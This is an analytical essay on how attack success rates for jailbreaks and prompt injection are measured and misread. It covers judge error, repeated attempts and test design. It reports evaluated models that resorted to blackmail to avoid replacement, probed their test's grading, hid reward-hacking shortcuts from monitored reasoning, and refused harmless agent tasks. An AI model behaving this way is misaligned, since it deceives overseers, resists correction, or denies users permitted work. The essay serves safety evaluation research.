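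Comparisons of attack success rates are misleading when the number of attempts differs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier paper in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2, while an established method succeeded on 31%. The new method sampled 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but the established method sampled only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

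Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition can achieve without any jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model and drew 50 responses to each, with sampling set to be more random than usual. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, although a different judge scored it. Some of a jailbreak's measured success may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than the attacker's skill.

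Another experiment shows why the average hides this. Over most of the range, making sampling more random barely changed the average success rate for a single response, which stayed at about 20%. But many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, while others worked less often, so the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose sharply.

Labs can fix this by publishing the rate at several numbers of attempts, along with the share of scenarios that failed at least once, as Anthropic does for some of its tests of Claude. These results still describe only the attacker used in the test. Attackers will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and worse if they keep repeating the same idea.

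A rate is also less precise when the test has few cases. Muse Spark 1.1's attack success rate on Meta's main jailbreak test was 0.5%, or one forbidden request out of 202. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.7%, so the test can't distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 requests from one that fails once in 50.

Related test cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In one of Meta's tests of coding agents, none of 294 injections succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1. If the 294 cases were independent, the true success rate would very likely be below 1%. But Meta made them by combining 21 tasks with seven places to hide the injection and two ways of leaking data. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, there would be only 21 independent cases, and the upper limit on the success rate would be about 13%.

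### Mistakes by the judge

Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags as successes. On average, the judge then reports a rate of

$$R = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose the true attack success rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. The reported rate is then $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99$, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are failed attacks.

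If further training halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only to 2.4%, and even a perfect model would score 2%. The same judge would be almost exactly right about a weak model, reporting 28.4% for a true rate of 30%. As models become more robust, false alarms make up more of the reported rate, so a judge that was good enough for last year's model may be useless for a newer one.

A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still make one look more robust than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both models and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. The judge's labels give an attack success rate of 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones on the first model, but catches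 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second.

Using the same judge for every model is not enough to make a comparison fair, because a judge's errors can affect some models or attacks more than others. Two kinds of judge often counted one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining a request as compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. Some jailbreaks make a model produce confused text, which common judges tend to count as a successful attack.

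The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to ignore these errors. In the Egida experiments, judge models often disagreed with people, and in Mitra's study of Gemma, they often disagreed with a larger model. Neither comparison had an undisputed right answer, so both measure agreement rather than accuracy.

Meta's two reports on Muse Spark show how much a published attack success rate can depend on the judge. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* from April 2026 gave version 1.0 a rate of 44.6% on the jailbreak test with 202 requests. In the July report, the same model's rate on the same test was 25.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 51.0%. In a footnote, Meta attributes the lower rates to changes in its judging system that reduced false positives. If the revised judge is right, about two fifths of the successes reported in April were false positives.

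A lab that knows its judge's error rates can estimate the true rate by rearranging the formula:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

With the numbers above, this recovers the true rate of 1%. But if the lab believes that the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of failures when the real figure is 2%, the estimate drops to 0.4%. For very robust models, it is safer to have people read every flagged response. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would flag about 288 responses, and the readers would identify 90 of them as real successes. They would not see the 10 successes that the judge missed, so they should also read a sample of the responses it passed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each type of attack.

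The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They found that only one of ten requests about politics clearly broke the AI provider's rules. Answering such questions is useful but worsens a model's robustness score, and training on them as attacks would teach the model to over-refuse. Meta dealt with this problem in AgentHarm, a public test of agents given malicious tasks, by having people and an AI system remove every case that did not violate Meta's policy, which left 108 cases.

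### Training and testing with the same attacker

A lab with a good attacker model has good reason to use it for both training and testing. If the attacker's success rate then falls, the defender may have become more robust in general, or it may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack this attacker tends to produce.

Suppose an attacker succeeds 20% of the time and three tricks account for four fifths of its successes. Training that blocks those three tricks and changes nothing else lowers the rate to 4%. A second attacker also succeeds 20% of the time but relies on those tricks for only a fifth of its successes, so the same training lowers its rate to 16%. A lab would report an 80% reduction if it tested only with the first attacker and a 20% reduction if it tested only with the second.

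Labs can keep different things out of training, and each choice supports a different claim.

| Kept out of training | What a low success rate then suggests | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Individual attacks | The model has not just memorised their wording | Another attacker may use other strategies |
| The attacker | The model resists strategies from another source | The two attackers may share strategies |
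| Tasks or tools | Resistance does not depend on familiar tasks | The attacks may still be familiar |
| A whole domain, such as coding | Resistance carries over to other kinds of work | The domain may be easier to defend |

OpenAI kept agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's training on attacks, and kept some attackers out of GPT-6 Astra's. Attackers with different labels may still be similar, because two models from the same lab may have learned similar tricks. He et al. grade how well existing strategies explain a new attack, and a lab could use such a grade to measure how much its test attacks overlap with its training attacks.

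Comparisons with other developers' models are even harder to interpret. Meta tested attacks that customers could place in the developer's instructions, having optimised the attacks against earlier versions of Muse Spark. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, 3.0% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.9% against GPT-5.5. The optimisation should make the attacks harder for Muse Spark 1.1 to resist, which would make its result more impressive. But if Meta had also trained the model on similar attacks, the test would be easier for it than for other developers' models. Without knowing which effect is larger, readers cannot conclude from the gap between 2.0% and 3.0% that Muse Spark 1.1 is more robust than Claude Opus 4.8.

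A test that only replays existing attacks is a poor measure of how a model will withstand a new attacker, even if the attacks are unfamiliar to the model. Replaying a fixed set takes few resources and allows exact comparisons, but the attacks are no longer optimised for the model under test. Gemini 2.5 did much worse once the attacker could adapt to it, as did the published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

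The word "adaptive" also has two meanings, which He and colleagues separate. Machine-learning researchers often use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, and security researchers for one who keeps querying the target and revising the attack. An attacker can have either advantage without the other, so a report that mentions only "adaptive attacks" leaves readers to guess which kind the model withstood. The tests by He and colleagues used attackers with both advantages, but left out attacks that need the model's gradients.

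Measured robustness can depend as much on the test setting as on the attack. The test in which Muse Spark 1.1 resisted all 294 injections used small, handmade coding tasks. Meta also ran a more realistic version, with 50 tasks from well-known software projects and injections in documentation that a coding agent would normally consult. Attacks on Muse Spark 1.1 then succeeded 24.2% of the time with one attempt and 68.2% with five. The simple test did not distinguish it from Claude Opus 4.8, which also had an attack success rate of 0% there, but only 1.5% and 8.3% on the realistic test.

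### Refusals that look like safety

An agent that often abandons tasks gives attacks fewer chances to succeed. Suppose an agent gives up on 60 of 100 tasks before it reaches the injection, and the injection hijacks it in two of the other 40. The attack success rate is 2% across all tasks, but 5% across the tasks in which the agent reached the injection.

Meta's July results on malicious and harmless agent tasks show that looking only at the attacks can be misleading. The harm score in the table measures how far the agent goes in carrying out the malicious tasks.

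| Model | Harm score, malicious agent tasks | Harmless agent tasks refused | Harmless chat prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 37.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3.4% | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 20% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

Across all four models, the safer a model was on agent tasks, the more often it refused harmless work. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the safer models scored better partly because they were more cautious in general. A developer who needs an agent for legitimate security work might reasonably choose any of the other three models over the one with a perfect harm score.

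The last column shows why over-refusal should be measured on agent tasks as well as in chat. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 3.3% of the harmless chat prompts but more than a third of the harmless agent tasks. If a lab trains an agent to resist attacks and then reports over-refusal only in chat, it hasn't shown that the agent will still do harmless tasks.

Refusals are also easier to count than other failures. In the chat test, Meta counts a false refusal when the model uses an explicit phrase such as "I cannot help with that". An agent can fail the user by skipping a step or stopping early without any such phrase. For injections, He and colleagues therefore measure how often the attack succeeds, together with how often the agent finishes the user's task with and without an attack.

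### Systems, models and moving baselines

Robustness figures are useful whether they cover a whole product or the model alone, but it is not useful to compare one lab's product with another lab's model. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 without its own filters. It also switched off rival models' optional filters where the providers allowed this, but it could not remove the checks built into the providers' services. Some rivals may therefore have had protection that Muse Spark lacked, in which case Meta's comparison understates Muse Spark's relative robustness.

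The same problem affects tests of capability. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one independent index to Claude Opus 4.8. The tester, Artificial Analysis, counted those answers, so the score reflects both models. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, only one of which simply included the fallback answers. Robustness testers could also publish two sets of scores, and report how many attacks each part of the system stopped.

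Adding safeguards around a model doesn't always help much. On a test of requests for help with cyberattacks, the April version of Muse Spark had an attack success rate of 9.0% on its own and 8.2% inside Meta's assistant. The refusal rate for harmless cybersecurity questions rose from 11.0% for the model alone to 17.6% in the assistant's slower reasoning mode and 30.3% in its faster one. Meta may have had other reasons for these safeguards, which also cover chemical and biological weapons. But the assistant's attack success rate alone doesn't show that nearly all of its resistance on this test came from the model, or that it refused harmless questions far more often than the model did.

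Baselines also change between reports. Comparing April's 44.6% for Muse Spark 1.0 with July's 0.5% for version 1.1 gives an improvement of 44 percentage points. Meta reran the old model with the new judge and found an improvement of 25 points, which is still large and is the better estimate.

One of Meta's other comparisons lacks such a rerun. In July, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 refused 16.5% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, but gave no figure for version 1.0. The April report gives 6.8% for version 1.0, on the test as it was before Meta filtered it. Rerunning version 1.0 on the filtered test would show whether the filtering explains the difference. When a rerun is impossible, a model that appears unchanged in both tests can serve as a rough check. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both reports, and its refusal rate changed little, from 6.9% to 5.7%. If Google's model had not changed in the meantime,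 Muse Spark probably did become more cautious on harmless agent tasks while its harm score fell.

### Models that notice the test

Every test relies on the assumption that the model will behave the same way in real use. That assumption is weaker if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested Muse Spark before its April release and found the highest rate of such recognition it had seen.

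Meta then used a classifier to search the model's written reasoning for any suspicion of being tested. The classifier found it in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from Meta's internal tests, according to the April report's summary, or 17.6% and 1.0%, according to its detailed section. The 17.6% figure matches the unweighted average of the rates for the six public benchmarks in the report's table. Counting every sample equally instead gives about 10%, because the largest benchmark has a low rate. The gap between public and internal tests is large by any of these measures. Meta suggests that the training data may have included text about the public tests, or that the internal tests were more realistic.

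A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its score only if it changes what the model does. Meta compared Muse Spark samples with and without voiced suspicion on ten tests and found a statistically significant difference on three. One of these, IHEval, tests whether a model follows the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions, as it must to resist a prompt injection. Muse Spark scored 87% when it voiced suspicion and 82% when it did not. It voiced suspicion in only 6.8% of the samples, so the effect on the overall score would be about a third of a percentage point.

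The effect was larger on one of the July tests, in which an agent could use blackmail or other harmful actions to avoid replacement. Muse Spark 1.1 voiced suspicion in 75% of the runs. It acted harmfully in 0.3% of those runs and in 4.1% of the others. The overall rate was 1.1%, but the rate in real use, where nothing would arouse suspicion, might be closer to 4.1%.

These comparisons don't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. A clumsily written scenario could reveal that it is a test and also make the right action obvious. The rates are also lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Labs can rarely run this check on rival models, because they can't read those models' full reasoning.

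The reports give Muse Spark's average rate of suspicion as 10.9% in April and 27.9% in July. The two averages cover different tests, so the rise doesn't show that the model became more suspicious. On DeceptionBench, which both averages include, the rate fell from about 36% to 29%.

Refusals in attack tests are hard to interpret because training is supposed to make a model suspicious of attacks. A model that refuses because it recognises a common jailbreak should also resist a real attacker who uses it, but one that refuses because the e-mail inbox looks artificial may fail in a real inbox. Training on large numbers of simulated attacks could encourage either behaviour. A lab could tell them apart by running the same tasks without an attack. If the model's reasoning mentions a test just as often on those tasks, the model is recognising the test from its setting rather than from the attack.

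Small mistakes in a test can make a model suspect that it is being tested. In about 30% of early runs of a test of coding agents, the agent showed signs of knowing it was in a test. Meta traced this to a bug that had left one of the test program's own commands in the prompt. Some agents followed the command to the test's files and tried to work out how the grading worked. After Meta fixed the bug and added checks, Muse Spark 1.1 voiced suspicion in 6 of 321 runs.

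### Training pressure on the measure

A measure can also lose its value if a lab trains on it. In MART, the same reward model selected the training data and scored the results, and its scores improved more than human ratings did.

The problem is harder to detect when the measure is the model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's October account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

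Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's longer report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the solutions fairly indicate how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently would rise from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by counting only the mentioned shortcuts would report a 10% improvement, even though the model took 26% more shortcuts overall. Someone who relied on the suspicious words would report an even bigger improvement.

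In a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But the run was small and not part of any production model, and it involved shortcuts on ordinary tasks, not attacks. A production model might react more or less strongly.

If a lab penalises an agent for reasoning that considers an injected instruction, the agent may stop writing about injections without getting better at ignoring them. OpenAI avoided a similar risk in *Deliberative Alignment* by hiding the reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning. A lab should keep at least one judge or monitor out of training and watch whether its results start to diverge from the training judge's.

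### What a lab would have to report

Labs rarely give enough detail to rule out these problems. Reuel and colleagues compared reports in cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same AI test result. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers had filled in none. The table lists the minimum information needed to interpret an attack success rate. It draws on the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues and adds the details that training on attacks makes necessary.

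| Item | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Success | What counts as a success, and the judge's two error rates for this model and type of attack |
| Attempts | The rate at several numbers of attempts, and whether the attacker could revise its attacks |
| Cases | The number of separate scenarios, how many failed at least once, and a confidence interval |
| Attacker | Its access to the model, its knowledge of the defence and its budget |
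| Overlap | Which of the test's attacks, attackers, tasks and domains also appeared in training |
| Configuration | The model version, reasoning setting, filters and any fallback model, with a separate result for the model alone |
| Usefulness | Tasks finished with and without attacks, and refusals of borderline requests, all in the same configuration |
| Baseline | The previous model's result with the current attacks and judge |
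| Test awareness | How often the reasoning mentions a test, and the success rate with and without such mentions |
| Training pressure | Whether the judge or monitor also supplied rewards or selected data during training |

With these facts, a reader could interpret a statement such as "0.5% of attempts succeeded". For example, a lab might add that attacks succeeded in 10% of 400 scenarios within 100 attempts, that people checked every success, that the attacker was not used in training, and that the agent finished 88% of its tasks under attack and 90% without attacks. The reader would then know that the weaknesses were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, that the judge had not inflated the rate, and that the agent had not resisted attacks by abandoning its tasks.

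To claim that training on attacks produced the result, the lab would also need to compare the model with a version trained without attacks, which the system cards do not do. The items in the table mostly require records that a careful lab would keep anyway.
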